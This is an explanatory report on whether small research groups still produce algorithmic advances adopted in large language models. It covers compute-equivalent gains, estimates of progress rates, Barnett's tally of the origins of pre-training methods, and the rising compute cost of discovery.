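# Can small research groups make major algorithmic advances in machine learning, and how would anyone notice?

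## What an algorithmic advance is and how its size is stated

In machine learning, engineers fit a computer program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Developers can improve the program by using more computing power, gathering more or better data, or finding a better way to learn from the data. An algorithmic advance is a change of method that reaches the same performance with less computing power or data, or makes a new level of performance possible.

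Computing power is expensive, and a few companies have far more of it than anyone else. But a better method can in principle come from anyone with an idea and enough hardware to test it. Who can build capable systems therefore depends partly on whether small groups still find such methods and whether outsiders would notice. Most of the evidence concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots, because researchers have measured gains in their training most carefully.

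### Training a language model

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at random values. Software cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the formula gives a probability for every possible next token. The lower the probability it gave the actual next token, the larger the error. An optimizer is the rule that uses each measured error to adjust all the parameters so that the error shrinks a little, and the cycle repeats over a vast amount of text. AdamW has long been the default optimizer. The architecture is the layout of the formula, including how earlier tokens influence the prediction of later ones. Most current language models use the transformer, introduced in 2017. Before it, the usual choice for text was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that processes tokens one after another.

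Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, is a measure of hardware speed. A common approximation for compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training, so lower is better. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to a typical p of about 5%, and a loss of 2.4 to about 9%. The loss never reaches zero, because no model can predict text perfectly.

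In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters with AdamW on C4, a public collection of web text. They used forty tokens per parameter and measured validation loss on 500,000 tokens. By the 6ND rule, the largest run required roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) took 10²⁵ FLOP as the budget of a leading model at the time, about fifty million times as much.

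### Who counts as a small group

A small group is an individual, a university team or a small company without a large laboratory's computing budget. A large laboratory is a company that trains models at or near the largest scale of its time. This report ignores headcount and classifies borderline cases by the computing budget for the experiments that established the gain.

A doctoral student's method counts as a small group's work if the student developed it on a university cluster, but as a large company's if the student developed it while visiting the company and using its machines. A start-up stops being small once it can pay for runs near the largest scale, however few people it employs. The relevant budget is the one it had when it published the method, not what it raised afterwards. A team of three inside a large laboratory does not count as a small group, since it can draw on the laboratory's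 hardware, code and unpublished results.

### Compute-equivalent gain

It is hard to say how much better a loss of 3.0 is than a loss of 3.1, so researchers convert the improvement into compute. Hernandez and Brown (2020) used this idea early on in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They multiplied a 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest experiments between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in efficiency to get a 7.5-million-fold growth in "effective" compute.

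Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as a function of scale. If the old method reaches some loss with compute C and the new method reaches the same loss with compute C/f(C), then f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain at C. A gain of 2 means the new method needs half the compute. The single multiplier people usually quote is the value of f at one compute budget, and the gain may differ at other budgets.

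Why it need not hold follows from the shape of the loss curves. In experiments, loss tends to fall with compute along a power law, so write

old method: L = E + a·C^(−α)

new method: L = E + a′·C^(−α′)

Here E is the irreducible loss, the part that comes from the unpredictability of text itself. The coefficient a sets the height of the curve, and the exponent α sets how fast the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. Now give the new method C/f and require the two losses to be equal. E cancels, which leaves

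a′·(C/f)^(−α′) = a·C^(−α)

and solving for f gives

f(C) = (a/a′)^(1/α′) · C^(1 − α/α′)

If α′ equals α, the power of C is zero, so the gain is scale-invariant and equals the constant (a/a′)^(1/α). If α′ is greater than α, the gain is scale-dependent and grows as C^(1 − α/α′).

Suppose, for illustration, that the old method has E = 2, a = 40 and α = 0.08, and that a new optimizer keeps the exponent but lowers a to 37.8. The gain is (40/37.8)^12.5, or about 2, at every budget, so cutting the reducible part of the loss by about 5% roughly halves the compute needed to reach a given loss. For the same reason, an error of just 1% in measuring the reducible loss shifts the estimated gain by about 13%.

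Now suppose instead that a new architecture has α′ = 0.10 and a′ = 79.8. The formula reduces to f(C) = (C/10¹⁵)^0.2, with these results:

| Compute used by old method (FLOP) | Loss reached | Compute needed by new method (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5.65 | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 0.4 |
| 10¹⁵ | 4.52 | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| 10²⁰ | 3.00 | 10¹⁹ | 10 |
| 10²⁵ | 2.40 | 10²³ | 100 |

A group limited to 10¹⁵ FLOP would see no benefit, and one limited to 10¹³ would conclude that the new architecture was worse. The invented exponents are close to real ones. Gundlach and colleagues fitted 0.067 for an LSTM and 0.093 for a transformer, so the transformer's gain over the LSTM grows as C^0.28, nearly doubling with each tenfold increase in compute.

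The formula assumes that both curves approach the same floor. If a method levels off above a given loss, no amount of compute will get it to that loss, and the gain there is undefined. Multiplying gains together is also unreliable. When Gundlach and colleagues combined improvements they had first tested one at a time, the product of the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

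### How fast the whole field improves

A twofold gain in efficiency is less impressive the faster the field is improving, and it is routine if the field doubles its efficiency every few months. Published estimates of the field's rate of improvement range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold per year, mostly because they measure different things.

The standard historical figure comes from the 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. They gathered results for about 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, all scored on Wikipedia text or on the Penn Treebank, another long-used test collection. They began with a scaling law that separates model size from data:

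L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too little text. They then let the "effective" values of N and D grow by a constant percentage each year relative to the real ones, and fitted those percentages to the data. Since compute is proportional to N times D, the two growth rates add up to a growth rate for effective compute. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months (95% interval about 5 to 14 months), or fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year.

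This estimate covers only pre-training, the long first phase of next-token prediction, and not the later tuning for instructions or reasoning. Ho told MIT's computer-science laboratory, CSAIL, that the approach does not measure progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics. It also assumes that every developer had equally good methods on any given date, which Ho later called "clearly false" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimate much too high or too low.

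For more recent models, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with a single capability score, fitted to the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests). They wrote a model's score as k·log(compute) + b, where k is how much the score rises per unit of log(compute) and b is the quality of the method. To estimate k, they needed models that differ in size but share a method. They had three such families, each a generation of Meta's Llama with four models. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), about 6, each year.

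The least reliable part of the calculation is k. Using Llama 2 alone gives about 4 times a year, using Llama 3.1 alone gives about 20, and the full range of uncertainty is 1 to 50. The calculation also assumes that gains are the same at every scale, and it excludes distilled models, which learn partly from the outputs of a larger model.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. Catch-up progress is how quickly the least compute needed to reach a capability falls after some model first reaches it. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the analysis draws a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that each reached the score with less compute than any before. The required compute falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and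 about 60-fold a year in a weighted average.

The separate lines range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. In the discussion under the full text of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic blamed two models that had used unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. A rerun without them gave an average of 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the point. Two other objections stood: developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks, and reasoning models shift part of the compute from training to use. Overall, MIRI expected 20-fold progress in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

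Catch-up should be faster than progress in methods, because a follower knows that the target is reachable and can train on the leader's outputs. The MIRI analysis counts distilled models, which the 2025 capability-score estimate excludes, and gains from later tuning, which the 2024 estimate excludes. It is a good guide to how soon a capability will become cheap, but a poor one to how much training methods have improved.

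Even with a fixed definition, the measured size of an advance depends on other choices. In image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) showed that the measured rate of progress might vary about tenfold with the performance threshold, because early models reach an easy threshold through compute alone, while a hard one makes nearly all the improvement look algorithmic. The result also depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. The gain in that series grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against an ordinary transformer. Their reconstruction of the years 2012 to 2023, which uses the LSTM as reference, gives a rate of about 2.1 times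 a year.

The estimates for language models count better training data together with better algorithms, except for the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, which leaves out gains from data. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the gains came from data, though he saw signs that architectures and optimizers were beginning to contribute more. Patel and Han, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), compared the change in model recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with the change in public text collections over the same years. They also found that data contributed more, but they caution that it would be naive to conclude from this that model work mattered much less. If these findings are even roughly right, architectures and optimizers have improved more slowly than any of the rates that include data.

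Informed guesses are towards the lower end of the range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, compares the 8-month halving with two other figures. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guesses a factor of about 4 per year, and a price-based estimate gives about 3. Ho's best guess for Epoch AI, which includes later tuning, is a factor of about 10 per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

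### When a gain is major

Measured against these rates, an advance is major if it alone produces at least as much progress as the whole field makes in a normal year, at the scale where developers would use it. The table converts two gains into the time the field would normally take to achieve them. A gain of 2 would be a very good result for a single new component, and 7.2 is the central estimate for the transformer by Ho and colleagues in 2024.

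| Estimate | Yearly factor | Time for the field to gain 2× | Time for the field to gain 7.2× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024: pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 8 months | 23 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025: capability score, no distilled models | 6 | 5 months | 13 months |
| MIRI, median: catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 | 3 months | 9 months |
| MIRI, weighted average: catch-up, 2023–2025 | 60 | 2 months | 6 months |

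For a new architecture or optimizer, the fairest comparison is the 2024 estimate, because it is the only one of these confined to pre-training. By that estimate, a major advance is a gain of about 3 times, though the error interval would allow a threshold from about 1.8 to 6. Because the estimated rate includes gains from better data, 3 is if anything a demanding threshold for a method that doesn't change the data. A gain of 2 times is valuable but not major by this standard, while the transformer qualifies, with a gain equal to nearly two years of progress.

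Even there, the size of the gain is uncertain. The estimate of 7.2 has a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7, and Ho and colleagues report that Hernandez and Brown had found a gain of 61 over an older design on one translation test. Anyone who claims a gain for a new method should therefore also name the old method, the task and the compute budget.

### Gains in data and in capability

A new method can reduce training compute, but it can also make better use of limited data, and compute can be the wrong unit for measuring that second gain. A method might extract more from each page of text while doing more arithmetic on it. Its compute-equivalent gain would then be below 1, but it would still be worth having once good text runs short. The natural measure is a data multiplier, the number of times more text that the old method would need to match the new one. This multiplier can be large. In the 2022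 Chinchilla scaling law, whose constants Gundlach and colleagues reproduce, the data term is 410.7/D^0.28, so halving that term by collecting text takes about twelve times as much of it.

Other advances let a model do something that its predecessor did not do at any budget tried. Training a model to follow instructions makes it far more useful but does not make pre-training more efficient. Reasoning models, which produce long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, are a mixed case. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to them was worth about a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, but the models cost much more to run, and a training multiplier does not include that cost. If the older method fails at every budget tested, there is no C to put into f(C). Anyone claiming such an advance then has to name the task, show how far the older method gets with a serious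 effort, and give the full cost of the new result, including the cost of each answer.

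## How often small groups have produced methods that large models use

Few developers still describe how they train their largest models, so a count of where the methods came from has to rely on those that do. Meta and DeepSeek, a Chinese company, each published a long technical report on a model that ranked among the best open models of 2024, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 respectively. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training methods that the developers used, drawn from these two reports and those on three earlier models in the same families. It classifies the paper each method came from as academic or industrial. Seven of the 36, or 19%, are academic. The list is public, so readers who disagree with a label can change it and recount.

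The industrial label covers both Google and a chatbot company in Shenzhen, so it needs to be split. Based on where the authors worked at the time, 24 of the 29 industrial entries come from large laboratories: seven from Google and DeepMind, five each from Meta and DeepSeek, three each from Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA, and one from OpenAI. DeepSeek counts as large despite its reputation for thrift because, by Barnett's estimates, the experiments behind its mixture-of-experts design used slightly more compute than DeepMind's study of the Chinchilla scaling law.

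The other five industrial entries came from people working wholly or partly outside large laboratories. The table lists these five alongside the seven academic entries. Attention is the step in which a transformer calculates how much each earlier token matters at the current position. A GPU is the kind of chip used for most training.

| Method and year | What it does | Where the authors worked | In the strict count? |
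|---|---|---|---|
| Warp specialization, 2014 | Gives different groups of threads on a GPU different jobs, such as fetching data and calculating | Stanford | Yes |
| Byte-pair encoding, 2015 | Builds the token vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols | Edinburgh | Yes |
| AdamW, 2017 | Shrinks every parameter a little at each step, separately from the correction for error | Freiburg | Yes |
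| RMSNorm, 2019 | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range with one cheap rescaling | Edinburgh | Yes |
| Rotary position embedding, 2021 | Encodes a token's position as a rotation, so that attention can depend on the distance between tokens | Zhuiyi Technology | Yes |
| FlashAttention, 2022 | Computes attention in blocks small enough for the GPU's fastest memory | Stanford, Buffalo | Yes |
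| 8-bit numerical formats, 2022 | Tests which 8-bit number formats are precise enough for training | Graphcore | No |
| LLM.int8(), 2022 | Multiplies mostly in 8 bits and keeps the few unusually large values in 16 | University of Washington, Meta, Hugging Face | No |
| Breadth-first pipeline parallelism, 2022 | Reorders the work when successive layers sit on different GPUs, so that they wait less | ServiceNow | No |
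| Context parallelism, 2023 | Splits one long text across many chips | Berkeley | No |
| Zero-bubble pipeline parallelism, 2023 | Splits the backward calculation in two, so that idle GPUs have something to do | Sea AI Lab | No |
| Annealing on high-quality data, 2024 | Ends training on cleaner text while the steps get smaller | University-led consortium with company members | No |

Zhuiyi is the clearest case of a small company producing a method that large models use. Its published experiments on that method, rotary embedding, used about 10²⁰ FLOP, less than the Edinburgh group used for RMSNorm.

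Two of the academic entries fail the same budget test. The consortium that studied annealing used 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP, more than DeepMind used for Chinchilla. The Berkeley team tested context parallelism on hardware as fast as about 400 H100s, a leading GPU at the time. The FlashAttention experiments needed the equivalent of fewer than three.

The remaining companies are harder to classify as small or large. ServiceNow sells business software, and Sea runs online shops and games. They aren't small, but they don't train models near the largest scale. Graphcore designed AI chips and could test number formats on its own machines. Tim Dettmers, who led the work on LLM.int8(), was a doctoral student at the University of Washington, but he had co-authors at Meta and his own ties to the company.

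A strict count includes only universities and small companies with small budgets, and gives 6 of 36, or 17%. A broad count includes all twelve rows of the table and gives 33%. The experiments at ServiceNow and Sea were small enough for a university to run (Sea's needed about 16 A100 GPUs), so adding those two to the strict count based on experiment size alone would give 22%.

Small groups are missing from some kinds of work. In the strict count, they produced two of the eight architecture methods, two of the seven that reduce the resources each training step needs, one of the four for data and one of the six for the training procedure. They produced none of the nine methods for spreading training over many chips, although the broad count includes three. Small groups produced neither of the two scaling laws in either count, which is hardly surprising, since fitting a scaling law for large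 models requires training a series of fairly large ones.

### How much the share depends on the counting rules

Thirteen of the 36 entries, including FlashAttention, leave the mathematics unchanged and only make it run faster or in less memory. They save time and money, but a model still needs essentially the same training operations to reach a given loss, so by a narrow definition they are engineering rather than algorithmic advances.

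Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own organisation's work, and notes that DeepSeek produced 5 of the 17 methods listed for DeepSeek-V3. Meta produced 4 of the 24 listed for Llama 3. Two of DeepSeek's five are its own versions or checks of methods that OpenAI and Meta had published, and those earlier methods have their own entries in the list.

| Entries counted | Total | Strict count | Broad count |
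|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36 | 6 (17%) | 12 (33%) |
| Only those that change the mathematics | 23 | 4 (17%) | 7 (30%) |
| Only those from outside the company using them | 27 | 6 (22%) | 12 (44%) |
| Published up to May 2022 | 18 | 6 (33%) | 6 (33%) |
| Published after May 2022 | 18 | 0 (0%) | 6 (33%) |

The most worrying result for small groups is that all six strict entries fall in the first half of the list by date. The latest, FlashAttention, from May 2022, is exactly halfway through the 36 entries. If the six were scattered at random, the chance that all of them would fall in the first half would be about 1%.

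Part of the explanation may be that the newest methods in a 2024 model are more likely to come from the developer's own staff, who could use them immediately. A method from 2017 is in the same model because it survived years of use by many developers, whoever invented it. Eight of the nine in-house methods fall in the later half, but removing them still leaves ten later methods with no strict entry among them, so in-house work cannot fully explain the pattern. The experiments behind new methods were also getting more expensive. Since the pattern became apparent only after sorting the list, and the list covers just two model families, it is better treated as a warning than as a measured decline.

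By contrast, small groups produced three of the five methods that Barnett lists for both developers. The five are the transformer, byte-pair encoding, AdamW, rotary embedding and ZeRO, a Microsoft method for dividing the contents of memory among GPUs. DeepSeek-V3 also uses RMSNorm and Google's SwiGLU, which Barnett lists only under Llama 3. Including them makes the count four of seven. Favouritism is unlikely to explain why two competitors chose the same method. The numbers are tiny, but small groups produced about as many of these shared methods as large ones did.

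### An earlier count that leaves universities out

Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, found that methods were much more concentrated in a few companies. They listed methods from a survey of language models, looked for the earliest paper on each, and checked which methods appeared in the ten largest publicly documented language models as of June 2023. Of 26 methods, 14 came from Google (not counting DeepMind), five from OpenAI and three from Meta. Across the ten models, they found 55 uses of Google's methods, 19 of OpenAI's and 13 of Meta's, or roughly four uses per method for each company.

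Comparing these 26 with Barnett's 36 doesn't show that small groups contribute almost nothing, because Cottier and his co-authors wanted to compare companies and so dropped every method whose authors were all academics. One of those was Adam, the optimizer that AdamW modifies. Anyone who wants to add the academic methods back can use the full dataset, Epoch's *Origin and occurrence of LLM innovations* (2023).

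Their rule for assigning credit also favours companies, because a company gets credit if even one author is affiliated with it. They credit Google with LayerNorm, the older technique that RMSNorm simplifies, although two of LayerNorm's three authors were at the University of Toronto and the third, Geoffrey Hinton, worked for both Toronto and Google.

The origins of some methods would be uncertain even under an impartial rule. Cottier and colleagues excluded weight decay, the parameter-shrinking step that AdamW treats separately, because its roots might go back to statistical work from the 1940s. They also found several candidates for the first paper on pre-normalization, which changes where rescaling happens inside a transformer, and had to pick one. They ask readers to treat their results on innovations with particular caution.

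### Who builds the models is a different question

Companies dominate model building, and people often cite this as proof that universities no longer matter. Companies accounted for 11% of the largest models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) covers 650 notable models. Among the quarter that used the most compute for their time, the share built by university laboratories fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, lists 95 notable models released in 2025. Companies built 87 of them (92%), universities built one on their own, and universities and companies built five together.

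Industry's share of models mostly reflects its share of spending, though. A company can own a model without having invented any of its methods, so industry's share of models could reach 100% without changing the share of methods that come from small groups. Universities had no part in building Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, and a tally of models counts Llama 3 as entirely industrial. Yet in Barnett's list, by the strict count, small groups produced 5 of Llama 3's 24 methods (21%) and 4 of DeepSeek-V3's 17 (24%).

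Control of the models may still affect ideas indirectly, by changing what academics work on. Besiroglu and his co-authors looked at about 1.2 million papers in 25 areas of machine learning. Between 2012 and 2021, purely academic teams' share of papers tended to fall more in areas where abstracts mentioned computing resources more often. Language modelling had one of the larger declines. This is a correlation between word counts and authorship, so it cannot show that a lack of hardware caused the decline. Many academics turned to studying models that companies had already trained and released. If fewer academics work on pre-training, they will find fewer ways to improve it, even if they are as inventive as ever.

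### Methods from later training and after 2024

Barnett's list stops at the end of pre-training, so it leaves out one of the best-known academic contributions to Llama 3. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published direct preference optimization (DPO), which tunes a model on pairs of answers that people have compared. The established technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a second model to predict people's ratings and then trains the language model to score well on them. DPO skips the second model and minimises one formula over the pairs:

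loss = −ln σ( β · [ ln(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here y⁺ is the answer people preferred and y⁻ is the one they rejected. π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the starting model gives the same answer. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move from the starting model. The loss falls when the model makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Meta used DPO in the later training of Llama 3.

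DPO simplified a kind of training that companies had played the larger part in creating. Cottier and his co-authors trace reinforcement learning from human feedback, instruction tuning and chain-of-thought prompting to papers with company authors. Reasoning models also came from companies, first OpenAI and then DeepSeek. A full count of later training methods, which nobody seems to have made, might therefore give small groups no larger a share than they have in pre-training.

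Gated delta networks, introduced in December 2024, are a newer example and harder to classify. Ordinary attention keeps a record of every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. A gated delta network has a memory of fixed size. At each token, it lets part of the old content fade and overwrites what it had stored under a similar key rather than adding to it. Alibaba used this method in its Qwen3-Next model in 2025. The paper's first author, Songlin Yang, was at MIT and the other two were at NVIDIA, while much of the earlier work on the delta rule came from universities. The method belongs in the broad count but not the strict one. The optimizer Muon, which came out of a public speedrun, is a clearer example of a small group's work.

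These cases show that small groups' methods still reached large models after FlashAttention. They cannot simply be added to the 36, because people remember them for succeeding, and there is no matching list of everything else those models used.

### Small teams and small budgets

Research on team size seems to offer a more general answer. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They found that small teams more often produced work that displaced what came before, while large teams more often developed existing ideas. Their measure was a disruption index based on later citations:

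D = (n₁ − n₂) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

n₁ is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of the sources in its reference list. n₂ is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of those sources, and n₃ the number that cite only the sources. A paper that makes its predecessors unnecessary gets a score near 1. One that people always cite together with its predecessors gets a score near −1.

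Critics object that the index also depends on citation habits. Suppose ten later works cite only the paper, five cite the paper and its sources, and 85 cite only the sources. The score is (10 − 5)/100, or 0.05. If reference lists then grow longer, and five of the ten works that cited only the paper add a courtesy citation to one of its sources, the score drops to (5 − 10)/100, or −0.05, though the paper is no less original. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) made this argument in detail in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*. In their reanalysis, the effect of team size was small.

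Even without that problem, the finding would be weak evidence about small groups in machine learning, because Wu and his co-authors counted authors, not computing budgets. SwiGLU has one author, Noam Shazeer, who worked at Google, while the annealing result has dozens, many of them at universities, so their measure would treat SwiGLU as the small team's work. The study gives some reason to expect original ideas from a few people working closely together, but large laboratories can also set up such teams.

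### What the lists cannot show

The biggest gap is unpublished work, which makes the share of small groups look too high. Barnett had to leave out closed models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. As an illustration, if these laboratories used another 36 methods of equal value that they had never described, the strict share would fall from 17% to 8% and the broad share from 33% to 17%.

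The gap is probably growing. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. The number of company papers among each year's 100 most cited AI publications fell from 17 in 2021 to 6 in 2024. Companies may be publishing less of their best work, although citation counts for recent papers are still changing and academics may be citing each other more. Anyone who repeats Barnett's exercise on the models of 2026 will have less published information to work with.

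A count also gives every method the same weight, though gains vary widely between methods. In Barnett's list the transformer is one entry, and so is SentencePiece, a program for cutting text into tokens. Gundlach and colleagues started from an estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and their small-scale ablations of key innovations explained less than a factor of 10. Barnett does not estimate gains and leaves that to future work. The transformer, which came from Google, is the only entry with an estimate in this report above the threshold for a major advance, a gain of about 3 times. A share of 17% or 33% therefore measures how often small groups contribute useful methods. Their share of major advances could well be lower, but the list includes too few major advances to estimate it.

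Researchers also change employers, so a paper's affiliations record only where people worked at the time, and a researcher's next idea may appear under another institution's name. Jianlin Su was at Zhuiyi when he introduced rotary embedding and later joined Moonshot AI, which trains some of the largest open models. Tri Dao published FlashAttention as a doctoral student and joined the company Together AI as chief scientist in 2023. About 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry in 2004, and almost 70% did in 2020. Some of the shift towards company papers must reflect the same kind of people doing the same kind of work for a different employer. The shift still matters to outsiders, because a company can keep the results to itself.

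### From a share to a chance per paper

Someone judging a new paper needs a different number. The lists answer the question of how many adopted methods came from universities. For a new paper, the question is how many university papers lead to an adopted method. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(adopted | academic) = P(academic | adopted) × P(adopted) / P(academic)

Barnett's list gives 7/36 for the first term on the right. The other terms can be estimated from Stanford HAI's counts of AI publications, which were about 102,000 in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024. If the count grew steadily between those years, the total for 2014–2024, the period Barnett's list covers, was roughly 2 million. Among the 2024 papers with known affiliations, 68.1% came from universities and 11.5% from companies. If those proportions held for the whole period, universities published about 1.4 million papers and companies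 about 240,000.

On these figures, one university paper in 200,000 introduced a method on the list, compared with one company paper in 8,000, so a company paper was about 25 times as likely to do so. Universities produced a fifth of the adopted methods but published six times as many papers as companies.

Most AI papers have nothing to do with pre-training, so both rates greatly understate the chance for a paper that does propose a new pre-training method. That chance depends heavily on how many such papers there are, which nobody has counted. If 1% of university papers and 3% of company papers proposed a way to improve pre-training, the chance would be about 1 in 2,000 for a university paper and 1 in 250 for a company paper, and the gap would narrow from 25-fold to 8-fold. Counting methods from only two model families also leaves out some that other large models used. If the count includes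 only a third of the academic ones, the chance for a university paper rises to about 1 in 700.

These are guesses based on a small sample, and they could easily be off by a factor of ten. Still, if a university paper claims a better way to pre-train language models, the chance that large models will adopt it is probably around 1% or less, before considering the paper's evidence.

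## How much computing power discovery takes

Small groups made fewer contributions after May 2022, possibly because the experiments behind new methods have become too expensive for them. Barnett compiled the list of 36 methods to measure how much compute such experiments use. A university could afford the experiments for half of the methods, but most of those methods are old.

### What the published experiments cost

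For each method, Barnett estimated the training compute of every model in the paper that introduced it, including ablations, and added up the results. Some authors supplied missing figures by correspondence. Barnett also calculated the hardware's peak speed from the number and type of chips. Needing a lot of total compute and needing a lot of hardware at once are separate obstacles. A group with little hardware can reach a large total by running it for months, but it can't test a way of coordinating a thousand chips without having that many.

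The 2017 Transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total to train its models, all on one machine with eight P100 GPUs. That machine's peak speed was 85 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP per second), less than a tenth of a single H100's. At full speed, the training would have taken five and a half days.

The table converts some of the totals into time and money on a machine with eight H100s, assuming the machine runs at 40% of peak speed and rents for $24 an hour. Both assumptions rest on figures in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* and the discussion below it. Meta reached about 40% when it trained Llama 3.1, and the researcher Andrej Karpathy put the cost of three hours on such a machine at $73.

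| Published experiments | FLOP | Time on eight H100s | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 3.5 hours | $85 |
| FlashAttention, 2022 | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2 days | $1,300 |
| Chinchilla scaling law, 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | 1 year | $220,000 |
| Multi-token prediction (Meta), 2024 | 3.85 × 10²³ | 4 years | $810,000 |

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 methods researchers could have developed with limited compute. Capping compute at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would capping hardware at eight H100s. The published experiments for each of the six methods in the strict count of small groups' work used less than 10²¹ FLOP, so a university could rerun any one method's experiments for under $1,500.

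The hardware result is less reassuring than it looks because Barnett found hardware details for only 23 of the 36 methods. The 13 methods without these details include all eight from 2024 and are mostly compute-intensive, with ten using more than 10²² FLOP.

Nine of the 36 methods needed a negligible amount of FLOP. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same calculation, which developers can check without training a whole model. But of the eight with hardware figures, five needed the equivalent of between 16 and 480 H100s. These five spread training over many chips or save memory when doing so. Small groups are absent from this work because they don't have that many chips.

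A stricter test, possible with Barnett's table, is whether a method's experiments would have stayed within both limits at once. For this test, the FLOP limit is 2 × 10²¹, roughly GPT-2's training compute.

| Limit | All 36 | First 18 (to May 2022) | Last 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²¹ FLOP | 21 (58%) | 15 (83%) | 6 (33%) |
| 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and eight H100s | 14 (39%) | 10 (56%) | 4 (22%) |

Barnett's "about half" is therefore an average of two quite different periods. None of the eight methods from 2024 fits within the FLOP limit.

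### How fast the cost is rising

Among the 27 methods that used a substantial amount of compute, total compute grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware capacity grew by a factor of 2.14 a year (1.44 to 2.76). Compute per dollar improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so a group would have had to nearly double its budget every year to keep up with the growth in total compute.

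Barnett calculates that if these trends continue to 2028, the median new method will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. At the prices above, renting the hardware for the experiments would cost around $2 million, which is far too much for most university groups. A large laboratory could easily afford it, since the computation and hardware are both 10 to 100 times less than developers used to train the leading models of 2025.

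The projection rests on little data, and the latest method with a hardware figure dates from November 2023. Six of the eight methods from 2024 are also the developers' own, and a company with a large cluster has little reason to keep its experiments small. That can't fully explain the large experiments, though, because the other two methods each used more than 10²³ FLOP.

More fundamentally, the data record how much computing power researchers used, which may be far more than they needed. The listed totals tend to be higher where researchers had more hardware. Barnett points out that under a tight limit, researchers would run smaller experiments and abandon weak ideas sooner. They might also turn to different kinds of ideas.

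The totals could also be too low by just as much, because they leave out failed experiments, the earlier research that a method builds on, and most of the later work that confirms it at scale. If one idea in ten succeeds and each attempt costs as much as the published experiments, the cost per success is ten times higher. That would be $850 for something like the Transformer, which a small group could afford, and $2.2 million for something like Chinchilla, which it could not.

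Barnett was interested in government policy, such as limits on the operations a developer may use (for instance, 10²¹ FLOP a month) or the hardware it may own. Barnett concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. The record up to May 2022 supports this well. But in the later half of the list, the GPT-2 limit would have excluded 12 of 18 methods, unless their developers could have managed with less computing power.

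### Gains that grow with scale

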